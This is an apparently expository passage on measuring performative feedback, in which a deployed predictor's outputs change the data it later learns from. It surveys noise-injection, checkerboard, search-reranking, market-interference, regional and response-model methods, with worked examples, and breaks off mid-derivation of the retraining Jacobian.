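For each action, the simplest estimator averages the next week's consumption separately at each level of current consumption, then weights these averages by how common each level is. It fails if some combination of action and current consumption never occurs.

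For linear systems, Cheng and colleagues propose a two-stage regression. Write A, B, C and D for the coefficients of f, g, h and r, and suppose the system starts at zero. Then u₁ = Cx₁ and x₂ = (A + BC)x₁ + ξ₂, so two regressions on x₁ estimate C and A + BC. One week later,

x₃ − (A + BC)x₂ = B(u₂ − Cx₂) + ξ₃,

so regressing the left side on u₂ − Cx₂ gives B. The mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, although the proof assumes that there is no shock in the final week. In the linear case, a longer record can also make up for having only one shock.

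Cheng and colleagues tested the first estimator on a simulated platform with 2,000 users and 1,000 items. A user rated an item one point higher if its topic had appeared in the last three recommendations. For one user and one topic, with a regularly updated recommender, the estimated average rating was 4.74 and the true average was 4.76. This estimate adjusted for only one past rating. Adjusting for three past ratings, to match the simulated users' memory, left four of 27 combinations without data after 751 rounds.

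The same problem appeared in data on avocado sales from 2015 to 2018, with price as the action and purchases as the response. Estimates that adjust for one past quantity imply that high prices reduced purchases by about 15 percent compared with low prices. With nine past quantities, histories that made up 26 percent of the data had no high-price observations, so high and low prices could not be compared for those histories. Because the true effect is unknown, the data don't show whether adjusting for a short history is enough.

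In another simulation, Cheng and colleagues let older events affect consumption directly. The two-stage regression still beat a method that adjusted for the whole history, unless data were plentiful and the older events' effects were at least ten times as strong as those of the previous week's events. This supports using a short history when data are scarce, but the simulated shocks were independent, so the result may not apply to persistent shocks.

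### Sensitivity along the platform's path

The estimated effect, 0.2 hours per video in the example, covers only one week, but the distribution map describes the data after users have finished responding. If the platform permanently recommends one more video, habit raises the eventual effect to 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4 hours. The platform responds to each permanent extra hour with 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 more videos. Going once around the loop therefore multiplies a change by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the system settles because this is below 1. An analyst who used the one-week effect would calculate 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 instead and underestimate the feedback by half.

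In theory, shocks of every size eventually produce every action, but a real log covers only the actions the platform took. This is a bigger limitation for a model with many parameters, because ten past updates can move a thousand parameters in at most ten independent directions. Using the log to predict the effect of an update in any other direction requires further assumptions about how people respond.

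## Randomized changes to a deployed model

An institution that relies on cutoffs and surges in demand is limited to the experiments that happen to occur. It can also create its own by randomly varying its predictions. It then knows why two similar people received different predictions, so it doesn't have to assume that shocks are independent or that outcomes would otherwise have changed smoothly across a cutoff. However, the random variation will make some predictions worse.

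### Noise in the published predictions

In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) designed an experiment of this kind for models that run inside large online systems. Suppose a search engine uses a classifier to score how likely a result is to be news, partly from how often people click on it. If the engine promotes results with high scores, people click on them more, so their scores rise at the next update and the engine promotes them further. Engineers could switch off the promotion to see what changes, but in a large system many other programs may use the score, and nobody can list in advance all the ways it might feed back.

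Unlike repeated refitting, this loop leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. The feedback comes through the features, which the method of predicting from predictions assumes are unaffected.

Let ŷᵢ be the model's current prediction for item i. The system publishes ŷᵢ + νᵢ instead, where νᵢ is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation s. Suppose that the model's next prediction for the item is

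aᵢ + λ(ŷᵢ + νᵢ),

where aᵢ is what the model would have predicted if nobody had used its output, and λ is the feedback slope. Regressing the next prediction on the noise then estimates

[Cov(aᵢ + λŷᵢ, νᵢ) + λ Var(νᵢ)] / Var(νᵢ) = λ.

The covariance on the left is zero because a random number generator produced νᵢ independently of the item. Any remaining relationship between the noise and the next prediction must have come through the outside world. A regression on ŷᵢ itself would not have this property, because popular results tend to stay popular, so successive predictions can be almost identical even when λ is zero.

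As with randomized forecasts, the standard error of the slope is about σ/(s√n), where σ is now the natural standard deviation of the next prediction and n is the number of items. With σ = 0.5, s = 0.25 and 100,000 items, it is about 0.006, so even a slope of 0.02 would be about three standard errors from zero. The formula assumes that the items vary independently.

An analyst can improve precision by first subtracting the part of the next prediction that the current one explains. If the current prediction explains three quarters of the variance, the remaining standard deviation is half the original, which improves precision as much as quadrupling the number of items would.

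With this linear feedback, a fixed model's predictions settle if the slope λ is between −1 and 1, but a bank cannot tell from this slope whether repeated refitting will settle. If higher interest rates cause defaults without changing any feature in the model, λ is zero, but the next refitted model will still be different. To measure that effect (the earlier α), the bank would regress borrowers' losses on the noise instead.

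### Curved feedback and jumps

The feedback may also be a general function f of the published prediction. Suppose two search results have the same raw score of 1, but the noise makes one appear as 0.9 and the other as 1.1. Their next scores will differ on average by f(1.1) − f(0.9). Repeating this comparison at every level of the score reveals the shape of f but not its overall height, because adding a constant to f changes none of the differences.

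In practice, Wager and colleagues first estimate m(y), the average next prediction among items whose raw prediction was y. This average absorbs trends and everything else that links one prediction to the next. They then fit f to the equation

next predictionᵢ − m(ŷᵢ) = f(ŷᵢ + νᵢ) − f̄(ŷᵢ) + error,

where f̄(y) is the average of f(y + ν) over all possible values of the noise. If f is a weighted sum of curves chosen in advance, ordinary least squares gives the weights.

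One of those curves can be a step. Suppose the engine promotes every result whose published score is above zero, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A result with a raw score of −0.05 will be published above zero about 31 percent of the time, and comparing results with similar raw scores that land on either side of zero reveals the jump. The analyst has to know where to look for a step, and only items close enough for the noise to carry them across it provide information about it. In the earlier example of forecasts that alternate between 0 and 1, noise of 0.1 would almost never reach the threshold at ½, so the experiment would miss the jump, as would a monitor of the Jacobian.

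Wager and colleagues simulated six feedback functions, including one with no feedback, and recovered the shape of all six from 100,000 pairs of predictions. They also ran a pilot study using a classifier from a working search engine. The search engine's engineers were about to connect the classifier more closely to other predictive systems.

The feedback in the pilot was artificial. The researchers took about 100,000 records from historical logs, used half to fit the classifier, and added feedback to the other half with about six rules. A typical rule raised one of an item's features by a random amount if that feature was already high and the published prediction was above zero. Predictions were measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), so zero meant a probability of one half. Over five simulated periods, the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the predictions.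 The estimated curve had roughly the right shape, even though the rules broke the assumption that feedback depends only on the published prediction. The pilot shows that the method can find feedback of a realistic size in realistic data, but not whether the search engine had any feedback.

### How much noise to add

More noise makes the slope easier to measure but the predictions less useful. Wager and colleagues calculate this trade-off for linear feedback. Ignoring the feedback adds λ²q to the mean squared error, where q is the average squared prediction. Estimating the slope and subtracting the feedback adds

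qσ²/(s²n) + s²

instead. The first term comes from error in the estimated slope and the second from the noise itself. Their sum is smallest when s² = σ√(q/n). With σ = 0.5, q = 1 and n = 100,000, the best noise has a standard deviation of about 0.04, and correcting the feedback is worthwhile only if λ is larger than about 0.056 in absolute value.

*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) gives an example from advertising. A classifier predicts whether a search has commercial intent, using the expected cost of an ad click as one of its features. Another team starts to use the classifier's scores, fetching more candidate ads for searches with high scores. More ads then compete for those searches, so clicks become more expensive, and the higher cost raises the scores further.

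They simulated a year of weekly predictions for 100,000 items with a feedback slope of 0.3, and each week used the estimated slope to correct the predictions. With noise of 0.1, the early predictions were about as bad as uncorrected ones, but they soon improved. Noise of 0.7 worked best of the values they describe. With noise of 1.3, the early predictions were poor, and the later ones never compensated for them. The predictions in this simulation grow during the year, which favors more noise than in the calculation above.

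The experiment works only if other teams never get the raw predictions. If a program reads ŷᵢ directly, the noise does not affect what the program does, and the regression misses any feedback through that program.

### A checkerboard of predictions

Small noise may not be enough when a model only assigns labels, such as "approve" or "reject". In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) temporarily replace the predictions entirely. They divide the range of one feature into bands and assign the two labels to alternate bands, in a checkerboard pattern. After a set number of cases, called a trial, the bands swap labels.

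Suppose a bank defines the bands by income. If approving people in one band encourages others with similar incomes to apply, that band's share of applicants should grow during the trial. When the bank swaps the labels, the growth should move to the neighboring bands. A recession could also change who applies, but its effect is unlikely to reverse with each swap.

For each trial and each label, the method compares the first 100 cases with the last 100 and records the change in density separately for correctly and incorrectly labeled cases. After all the trials, a Mann-Whitney test compares the two sets of changes by rank to check whether they differ. The method reports feedback if the p-value is below 0.01.

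Gower-Winter and colleagues tested this on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, with 50 runs per setting. In their simulator, a label that matches a target makes similar cases more common if the feedback is self-fulfilling and less common if it is self-defeating. The feedback's strength is how much one such label adds to or subtracts from the weight of a cluster of similar cases. The table shows how often the method reported feedback in two sets of runs.

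| Strength of feedback | Self-defeating | Self-fulfilling, in one class only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

Longer trials made detection more likely because the feedback had more time to build up. The weakest feedback in the table looked the same as no feedback.

The false-alarm rate ranged from 0 to 20 percent across all the experiments. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this promising, but a test with a threshold of 0.01 should give a false alarm in about 1 percent of runs for each class. One likely reason for the excess is that the Mann-Whitney test assumes independent samples, while both sets of changes come from the same windows of data. If one system in ten had feedback, and the method caught 95 percent of those cases with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, about half of all alarms would be false.

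The method still worked despite sudden outside changes, unless they came more often than the labels swapped. A gradual change can still cause errors if a group of cases drifts from one band into the next during a trial. The researchers also added artificial feedback to three real datasets. Detection was nearly perfect for water quality and loan approval except at the weakest setting, but it failed completely for credit card fraud, where only 0.17 percent of cases were fraudulent.

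Detection also became harder when the institution kept its own model running alongside the checkerboard. In one setting, the method found feedback in every run when the checkerboard labeled all the cases, in 58 percent of runs when a fixed classifier handled a random quarter of them, and in 4 percent when the classifier handled half. The classifier's own feedback soon brought the data to a stable state, leaving little change to detect. Logs of predictions also become less informative as a system settles.

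Using the checkerboard can seriously degrade the service. The pattern depends on only one feature, so with two equally common classes it could easily mislabel half of the cases. A bank would have to approve loans it expected to lose money on and reject good customers. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that this may be infeasible or unethical. The result is also only a yes or no, so even a correct detection does not show whether refitting will converge.

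### Rearranging search results

Outsiders can sometimes run an experiment without the platform's help. To measure performative power, the largest average change that a platform could cause in people's data through a stated set of actions, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, built a browser extension called Powermeter that rearranges Google and Bing results before the user sees them. The legal background to the study was the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favoring its own shopping service in search results.

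Eighty-five volunteers used the extension between September 2023 and January 2024, and it recorded about 57,000 clicks, nearly 99 percent of them on Google. For each search, Powermeter randomly chose to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, hide the ads and shopping boxes, or hide them and also swap the top two results. A repeated search kept the same arrangement. The changes took about 40 milliseconds, too little for users to notice. The extension stored the position of each click but not the search terms or the websites visited.

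When the extension moved Google's top result down one place, the share of searches in which people clicked on it fell from 43 to 24 percent. The paper gives the relative loss as 42 percent in its introduction and 44 percent in its detailed results. Moving the result down two places lowered the share by 27 percentage points, or more than half.

The effect was larger when combined with ads and shopping boxes. A result that appeared second on a page with these elements received 66 percent fewer clicks than the same result at the top of a page without them. This figure covers only searches for which Google would normally show a shopping box, about 3 percent of the total, so it is based on fewer than 2,000 clicks, divided among several arrangements.

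To see why these results bound performative power P from below, let the outcome be whether the user clicks on the result that Google normally puts first. Then

P ≥ average change per search ≥ change in the average = 0.43 − 0.24 = 0.19.

The first inequality holds because swapping two results is one of the permitted actions. The second holds because individual changes can cancel in the average, as they did for the viewers who switched from news to sport. Nobody can observe the same search under two arrangements, so the experiment measures only the averages, which can understate P but not overstate it.

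The bound applies to searches like those in the study. The researchers recruited volunteers personally or by email, so the volunteers may not represent all users. However, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that the Commission reported an effect of similar size for a two-place move in the United Kingdom.

They also calculate what the bound could mean for a competing shopping site. Suppose 80 percent of the site's visitors come from Google, and 70 percent of those arrive when the site is among the top two results. If a rearrangement reduces the site's clicks by 66 percent when it is in first place and somewhat less when it is in second, Google could redirect about 30 percent of the site's traffic. Some of these numbers are assumptions, but an investigator could replace them with figures from the site's own records.

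The experiment cannot be used to estimate the sensitivity ε, because outsiders do not know how far the parameters of Google's ranking model would have to move to swap two results. But it shows what could happen if a search engine refitted its ranking to raw clicks. In every arrangement, the first result received the most clicks on average. Each order therefore produced data that seemed to confirm it, so the researchers describe all of them as close to performatively stable. However, the usual top result received more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were placed first, which suggests that Google's normal order reflects relevance as well as position.

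The analysis assumes that rearranging the results of one search does not affect what people do in later searches. This is plausible for small changes that users don't notice. The Commission's experiment on Bing had to stop after a week because users reacted to the poorer results. If a search engine made such a change permanently for everyone, users might learn to look further down the page, and website owners might redesign their sites or buy more ads. Random changes to individual searches cannot reveal these responses.

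### What individual randomization misses

Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. In the earlier example of spillovers between neighboring borrowers, an experiment with independent noise would measure a slope of only 0.6, but the slope that matters for refitting is 1.1.

*Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Wager and Xu, 2021) analyzes interference that works through market prices. It defines the direct effect as the average effect of a person's treatment on their own outcome, and the indirect effect as the total effect of one person's treatment on everybody else. In a market of n people, one person's treatment changes anyone else's outcome by only about 1/n, but there are n − 1 others, so the total can be as large as the direct effect. The sum of the two effects measures what happens if a policymaker slightly raises everyone's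 chance of treatment. A standard randomized experiment estimates only the direct effect, however many people take part.

For a market with one price, the indirect effect in a large market is

−(effect of price on the average outcome) × (effect of treatment on excess demand) / (effect of price on excess demand),

where excess demand is demand minus supply. The formula follows from the condition that prices balance supply and demand. If treatment changes excess demand, the price must move until the balance returns, and this movement affects everyone's outcome.

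Suppose treatment raises a borrower's forecast by 100 dollars. The higher interest rate forces some people to sell their homes, which lowers excess demand for houses by 0.02 per borrower. A 1 percent fall in house prices raises excess demand by 0.01 per borrower, so if the bank treats everyone, prices must fall by 2 percent. Each 1 percent fall adds 25 dollars to the average loss because the collateral is worth less, so the indirect effect is 50 dollars. If the direct effect is 60 dollars, an ordinary experiment gives a slope of 0.6 when the true slope is 1.1.

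To measure the price responses, Munro and colleagues also randomly raise or lower the price each participant faces by a small amount, for instance by changing a platform's fees. These changes average zero and are small enough that the market price barely moves. Regressing people's demand, supply and outcomes on their own price changes gives the remaining parts of the formula, so the platform can learn the effect of a market-wide change without making one.

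The drawback is low precision. With n participants, the error in the estimated direct effect shrinks like 1/√n, but the error in the indirect effect shrinks like 1/(h√n), where h is the size of the price changes. Since h must shrink as the market grows, adding participants improves the indirect estimate more slowly than usual. If h is proportional to n^(−1/3), which their theory allows, its error falls like n^(−1/6), so making the estimate ten times as precise takes a million times as many participants.

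The method also requires that people influence one another only through prices that the experimenter can observe and perturb. A platform can randomize its fees, but a bank cannot easily give each borrower a different house price. The requirement fails when people gossip about how to get a loan or pick up habits from friends, because that influence doesn't pass through prices.

### Slightly different treatment in different regions

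If the form of the interference is unknown, an experimenter can randomize whole groups. For example, all borrowers in one city might get the current model and all borrowers in another a new one. Each city's data then include the effects that its residents have on one another. This works when few effects cross between cities. Munro and colleagues point out that there may be no good way to divide a closely connected market into groups, and that an experiment with a few large groups has much less statistical power than one with many individuals.

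Viviano and Rudder (2020), in *Policy design in experiments with unknown interference*, developed a design for a small number of large regions. The experimenter forms pairs of similar regions and treats a share p + h of people in one and p − h in the other. The estimated slope is

(average outcome at p + h − average outcome at p − h) / 2h.

If data from before the experiment are available, each region's average outcome is replaced by its change since then, which removes permanent differences in level between regions. The slope includes both the direct effect and spillovers within a region. A smaller h makes the slope more local, but dividing by 2h then magnifies the noise more. For n people per region, the recommended h is proportional to n^(−1/3).

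They tried the design with a charity that phones farmers in Pakistan with local weather forecasts. The main experiment covered about 287,000 farmers in 25 counties. In the first wave, the charity called about 40 percent of farmers in some counties and 60 percent in others. In the second wave, the shares were 60 and 80 percent. The outcome was an index of how far farmers' predictions of the next day's temperature differed from the professional forecast. Negative effects in the table mean smaller differences, and the one-sided p-values are in brackets.

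| Effect on the index | Around a 50% share | Around a 70% share |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving calls oneself | −0.90 (0.08) | −0.66 (0.09) |
| Raising the share, on farmers without calls | −6.39 (0.06) | 0.65 (0.43) |
| Raising the share, total | −4.00 (0.02) | −0.31 (0.41) |

When about 50 percent of farmers received calls, comparing farmers with and without calls would have revealed less than a quarter of the total effect. Most of the effect seems to have come from farmers passing on the forecasts, which 80 percent of those surveyed said they did. When about 70 percent received calls, the estimated spillovers were close to zero. A slope estimated at one level of treatment can therefore be badly wrong at another, even in the same counties.

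These estimates are imprecise. The first wave had only 259 survey responses for the main outcome, and without earlier data, Viviano and Rudder had to assume that the counties started at the same level. The results were much noisier when they used 5-percentage-point differences in the share instead of 10-point differences.

A bank could use the same design to estimate the slope that matters for refitting by raising all forecasts by 50 dollars in one region, lowering them by 50 dollars in another, and comparing the average losses. With 10,000 loans per region and individual losses that vary by 1,000 dollars, sampling error alone gives the slope a standard error of 0.14. This is only slightly worse than the 0.1 the bank would get by adding noise of 100 dollars to 10,000 individual forecasts.

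The greater danger is a shock to a whole region, such as a factory closure. If such shocks typically move a region's average loss by 50 dollars, they add an error of about 0.7 to the slope from one pair of regions, and more loans would not reduce it. Viviano and Rudder's theory rules out such shocks by assuming that each person's outcome depends on only a small part of the region. A bank that could not rely on this assumption would need about 50 pairs of regions to get the standard error down to 0.1.

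## Assuming a form for how people respond

An experiment measures how people respond to the models it deploys. To predict the response to any other model, an analyst has to assume a form for that response, for instance that doubling a change in the forecast doubles the change in losses. With a strong enough assumption, a few deployments determine the response to every model, which also gives an upper bound on ε.

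### A linear shift

The simplest form is a straight-line shift of the data:

z = z₀ + Mθ,

where the distribution of z₀ does not depend on the model, and M is a matrix with one column per parameter. Every data point moves by the same amount, so the Wasserstein-1 distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is the length of M(θ − θ′). The sensitivity ε is therefore the spectral norm of M, also called its largest singular value.

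The bank in the earlier example makes separate forecasts for shop loans and household loans. Suppose its average losses on shop and household loans are 1 and 1 when both forecasts are 0, 1.5 and 1 when only the shop forecast rises to 1, and 3 and 1.5 when only the household forecast does. Subtracting the first pair from each of the others gives the columns of M, (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). This is the same matrix as before, so ε is again 2.12. A bank with ten parameters would need eleven deployments if its averages were exact, compared with 9.8 million in the earlier calculation, which assumed only a limit on curvature.

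Real averages contain errors, so *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2024) analyzes a regression on randomized deployments. The bank draws each deployed model θᵢ at random around zero, records the data zᵢ as deviations from their usual average, and chooses the M that minimizes the sum of ‖zᵢ − Mθᵢ‖². With high probability, the largest singular value of the error in M is at most a constant times √((p + d)/n), where p is the number of parameters, d the number of data features and n the number of deployments. The error in ε is no larger than this.

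Randomizing the forecasts also keeps drift from biasing the estimate, because a recession is then no more likely to coincide with high forecasts than with low ones. Drift still adds noise. If monthly shocks typically move the average loss by 50 dollars and the random forecasts have a standard deviation of 100 dollars, the slope estimated from ten monthly deployments has a standard error of about 0.16.

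For a bank that refits averages, M is also the Jacobian of the retraining map, so the same regression also estimates the map's spectral radius. But this estimate can be far less accurate than the estimate of ε. In the two-forecast example, an error of 0.125 in the entry of M that should be zero changes ε by at most 0.125, but it can raise the spectral radius from 0.5 to 1, the threshold for convergence.

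The analyst can also leave a parameter out of the regression. Lin and Zrnic show that if the parameters vary independently, the other columns are still estimated correctly. A bank that forgot its household forecast would correctly estimate the effect of the shop forecast but report an ε of 0.5, less than a quarter of the true value.

### When a wrong form is good enough

Lin and Zrnic's plug-in method works with any family of distribution maps, including families that don't contain the true map. The analyst deploys a range of models and fits the family to the results. The analyst then computes, without further deployments, which model would have the lowest loss after deployment if the fitted map were true.

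The excess risk is the chosen model's average loss after deployment minus the lowest loss any model could achieve. Lin and Zrnic prove that

excess risk ≤ 2 × (misspecification error + sampling error).

The misspecification error is the largest error in any model's estimated loss when the estimate uses the family's best fit to unlimited data. The sampling error is the largest further change in any model's estimated loss that comes from fitting to finite data. The factor of 2 arises because the analyst may both underestimate the loss of the chosen model and overestimate the loss of the truly best one.

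For many families of assumed forms, the sampling error shrinks roughly like n^(−1/2), where n is the number of observations. A method that assumes no form avoids the risk of assuming a wrong one, but for one such method the guaranteed bound on the error shrinks only like n^(−1/(p+1)), where p is the number of parameters. With ten parameters and 10,000 observations, the first factor is 0.01 and the second is 0.43.

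A wrong form can help, as in this coin-tossing example based on theirs. The forecast chance of heads is θ, and the true chance is 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.3θ². The analyst wrongly assumes a straight line, 0.5 + bθ. With unlimited data from forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fitted b is 0.325.

| Method | Forecast | Average squared error after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore feedback and forecast 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
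| Refit repeatedly | 0.736 | 0.194 |
| Plug in the wrong straight line | 0.964 | 0.117 |
| Best possible | 1 | 0.1 |

The straight line's estimate of the loss is off by at most 0.075, so the excess risk is at most 0.15. The actual excess risk is only 0.017, compared with 0.094 for repeated refitting. This bound alone would not have shown that the wrong model was better, because that requires twice the total error to be smaller than the excess risk of the alternative.

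A model that is good enough for choosing a forecast can still give a poor estimate of sensitivity. Near θ = 1, the chance of heads rises by 0.7 per unit of θ, so the true ε there is 0.7, more than twice the fitted 0.325. More data would not correct this, because the regression averages a slope that varies between 0.1 and 0.7.

In simulations with five and ten parameters, Lin and Zrnic fitted a straight-line shift to data whose response also had a squared term. The excess risk of their plug-in method fell quickly, then levelled off at a value that depended on the size of the squared term. A search that assumed no form improved slowly, and retraining that ignored the feedback soon got stuck at a suboptimal model. Lin and Zrnic acknowledge that their method may be of limited use to someone who knows very little about how people respond.

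### Recovering people's costs

Economists often derive the form of the response from people's incentives. Suppose a person with features x can change them to x′, and their payoff is the score θᵀx′ minus a penalty of ‖x′ − x‖²/(2b) for the change. The best choice is x′ = x + bθ, a linear shift with ε = b. The analyst then needs to estimate only b, which is larger when features are easier to change.

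Bracale, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction*, drop the quadratic cost and let the data determine the distribution of costs. They make three main assumptions:

- People choose from a short list of actions, and the model affects the data only through these choices.
- The analyst knows what the data look like for people who take each action.
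- Each person takes the action with the greatest benefit minus cost. The analyst can calculate the benefit under any model, but the costs vary from person to person.

The main example is a labor market in which an employer hires everyone who scores above a cutoff on a test, and workers decide whether to train. Suppose the job pays 50,000 dollars, and 80 percent of trained workers pass, compared with 30 percent of untrained ones. Training is then worth 50,000 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 25,000 dollars on average. If 40 percent of workers train, the employer can infer that training costs those workers at most 25,000 dollars each. Now suppose a much stricter cutoff would pass 55 percent of trained workers and 5 percent of untrained ones. Training would still be worth 25,000 dollars on average, so the employer can predict, without trying the new cutoff, that 40 percent would train under it too.

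Each deployed cutoff gives one point on the curve of training costs. The estimator is the curve that never falls and is closest to the observed shares, with larger samples weighted more heavily. If equal samples gave shares of 40 and 38 percent at incentives of 25,000 and 30,000 dollars, the fitted curve would be 39 percent at both. The error shrinks roughly like n^(−1/3), where n is the number of workers, so halving it takes about eight times as many workers. With two actions, this rate does not depend on the number of parameters in the model, because only the incentive matters.

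The employer can work out what share of workers trained without seeing who did. If 50 percent of all workers pass, that share must be (50 − 30)/(80 − 30) = 40 percent. The assumed benefit does not have to be exactly right either. An employer who thought the job was worth 100,000 dollars would estimate every cost at twice its true value but still predict the right shares.

Bracale and colleagues also work out which cutoffs to deploy. A share is noisiest near one half, so the best design puts more deployments there. Since nobody knows the shares in advance, the method starts with evenly spread incentives and updates the design in rounds, each twice as long as the last. In simulations of the labor market with three different cost distributions, the design approached the best one, but the simulated workers followed the assumed rule.

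Estimating ε from this curve requires its slope. The distance between the data from two deployments is the change in the share of workers who train, multiplied by the distance between trained and untrained workers' data, so the local sensitivity depends on the slope of the cost curve. The basic estimate of that curve is a step function, whose slope is zero on every step and infinite at every jump. Bracale and colleagues also fit a smooth rising curve, which has a usable slope, but its slope can be inaccurate even when the curve itself is accurate.

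### The Kenya experiment

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested a cost model on real people. In Kenya, many lenders decide who gets a small loan by analyzing how applicants use their phones, which gives applicants a reason to use them differently. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that paid people according to their phone use. They recruited 1,557 adult smartphone owners in Nairobi, and the app recorded more than 1,000 features of their behavior.

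The final results appear in a revised version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025). In some weeks the app paid participants regardless of what they did, which showed their natural behavior. In other weeks it offered a randomly chosen payment for a randomly chosen behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The model assumes quadratic costs, so

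behavior = natural behavior + personal ease × payment / cost.

The random payments show the cost of each behavior, and differences between participants' responses show how much ease varies from person to person. The table gives some of the estimated costs and the responses they imply for a person of typical ease.

| Behavior | Estimated cost | Weekly change per US cent offered |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
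| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Average call length, in seconds | 3.1 million | 0.0000003 |

People who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9 percent easier to change their behavior. If we also count differences that the survey did not explain, the person at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as the person at the 10th.

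Under this model, ε is the average ease divided by the lowest cost, or about 29 texts for each extra cent of reward per text. But a large ε need not change the refitted model much, as with the bank that fits only the mean. If everyone found texting equally easy, they would all send the same number of extra texts, and a refit would change only the constant term. The rule becomes less accurate because some people respond more than others.

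The researchers then compared two rules for guessing participants' characteristics, such as income or performance on an intelligence test. The standard rule was fitted to natural behavior using LASSO, a regression method that keeps only a few features. The manipulation-aware rule minimized the error expected after people had responded to the rule. For income, the standard rule added 0.625 cents to the payment for each call made and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The manipulation-aware rule kept most of the weight on calls but cut the weight on sent texts by almost three quarters.

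Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they had the desired characteristic. Some saw the exact rule and a calculator for their earnings, while others knew only which characteristic the app was predicting. The table gives the typical payment error, in dollars, across all characteristics.

| | Standard rule | Aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden, measured | 3.78 | 3.71 |
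| Disclosed, predicted by the cost model | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Disclosed, measured | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When participants could see the rule, the aware rule's error was 11 percent lower (p = 0.021), though for income alone the advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.495). When the rule was hidden, the difference was small and uncertain (p = 0.089). The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) explains that the researchers favored characteristics for which the two rules differed substantially, a criterion that was not in their original plan. The overall advantage may therefore be larger than in a typical prediction task.

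The cost model predicted the aware rule's error well but greatly overestimated how much disclosure would hurt the standard rule. It predicted that disclosure would increase the error by about 4.1 dollars, but the actual increase was about 0.9. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding rules that are easy to manipulate and may not need precise cost estimates. A convergence monitor would need precise estimates, because overestimating feedback nearly fivefold would make a safe value of 0.2 look like 1.

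The comparison between hidden and disclosed rules also shows that people's response doesn't depend only on the model's parameters. When participants could see the rule, about 75 percent of the estimated changes in their behavior were in the rewarded direction, compared with 39 percent when they couldn't. If a lender's formula leaked, the lender's distribution map would change without any change to the model.

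A fitted cost model can also be used to simulate refitting before anyone tries it. When Björkegren and colleagues did this for income and intelligence, accuracy came close to the aware rule's after about four rounds of refitting, then fell. For intelligence, it eventually dropped below the original rule's accuracy.

### Responses that nobody has found yet

All these methods rely on data about past behavior. The Kenya study estimated costs for about sixty of the app's 1,000 features, and those estimates reflect only the methods that participants knew. Björkegren and colleagues mention a fraudster who studied a lender's decisions for months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day. Data from before that day would have shown little sign of this.

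Suppose one participant in a hundred discovers an app that sends texts automatically, which makes texting a hundred times easier. The average ease almost doubles, and so does ε, from 29 to about 57 texts per cent. The costs measured earlier were correct at the time, and a larger sample would not have revealed the app. Repeating the experiment might not reveal it either, because an increase of 28 could be due to chance. A direct regression in the study estimated the response at 24.5 texts per cent, with a standard error of 16.

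A new strategy can also change the form of the response. When the researchers surveyed people online about how phone users would respond to payments, one respondent noticed that some of the payments per second exceeded the price of a call, and planned to phone a friend and leave the line open all day. This plan loses money until the payment exceeds the price of a call, at which point the best response is to call for as long as possible. A quadratic cost curve fitted to small payments would miss this jump.

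In the labor market example, the equivalent is leaked test answers. If the leak raised the pass rate of untrained workers from 30 to 60 percent while 40 percent of workers still trained, 68 percent of all workers would pass. An employer still using the old pass rates would calculate that 76 percent had trained, because the estimator has no category for cheating and attributes the extra passes to training.

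Björkegren and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by using focus groups to find the most effective ways to change each behavior, then discussing methods with every participant. They compare this to hiring "white hat" hackers to find security weaknesses. The approach makes the estimated costs more realistic, but it covers only the methods that the focus groups thought of. Predicted costs are a weak substitute for measured ones. In the later survey of 171 people, the correlation between the two was only 0.30.

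Lin and Zrnic's bound limits the harm from a small group with an unknown response if losses are bounded. Suppose a share q of people behave arbitrarily, the rest follow the fitted family, and no loss exceeds B in absolute value. Misspecification then adds at most 4Bq to the excess risk, which is 0.04B if the group is one person in a hundred. No similar limit applies to ε, because even a tiny group can move its data arbitrarily far in response to a small change in the model.

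The bank can at least compare the outcome of each new deployment with what its fitted model predicted. A large discrepancy would show that the assumed form no longer holds, but only after people have responded. A monthly comparison would usually come too late to catch someone who needs only a day to respond.

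## Estimating the derivative of the retraining step

To judge whether refitting will settle near its current model, a bank needs to know how the next refitted model would change if the deployed one changed slightly. That rate of change is the Jacobian ∇G. This is much less than a fitted response model has to capture, since that model must be accurate for every possible deployment. Gao and colleagues estimate ∇G without assuming a form for the whole distribution map.

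### Deriving the formula

Let F(θ, θ′) be the average loss gradient at a candidate model θ′, measured on the data that θ produces. The refitted model G(θ) is the candidate at which this average is zero, so

F(θ, G(θ)) = 0 for every θ.

Because the left side is always zero, its derivative with respect to θ is zero too. A change in θ affects the left side in two ways.

1. It moves the fitted model. This contributes H∇G(θ), where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the loss.
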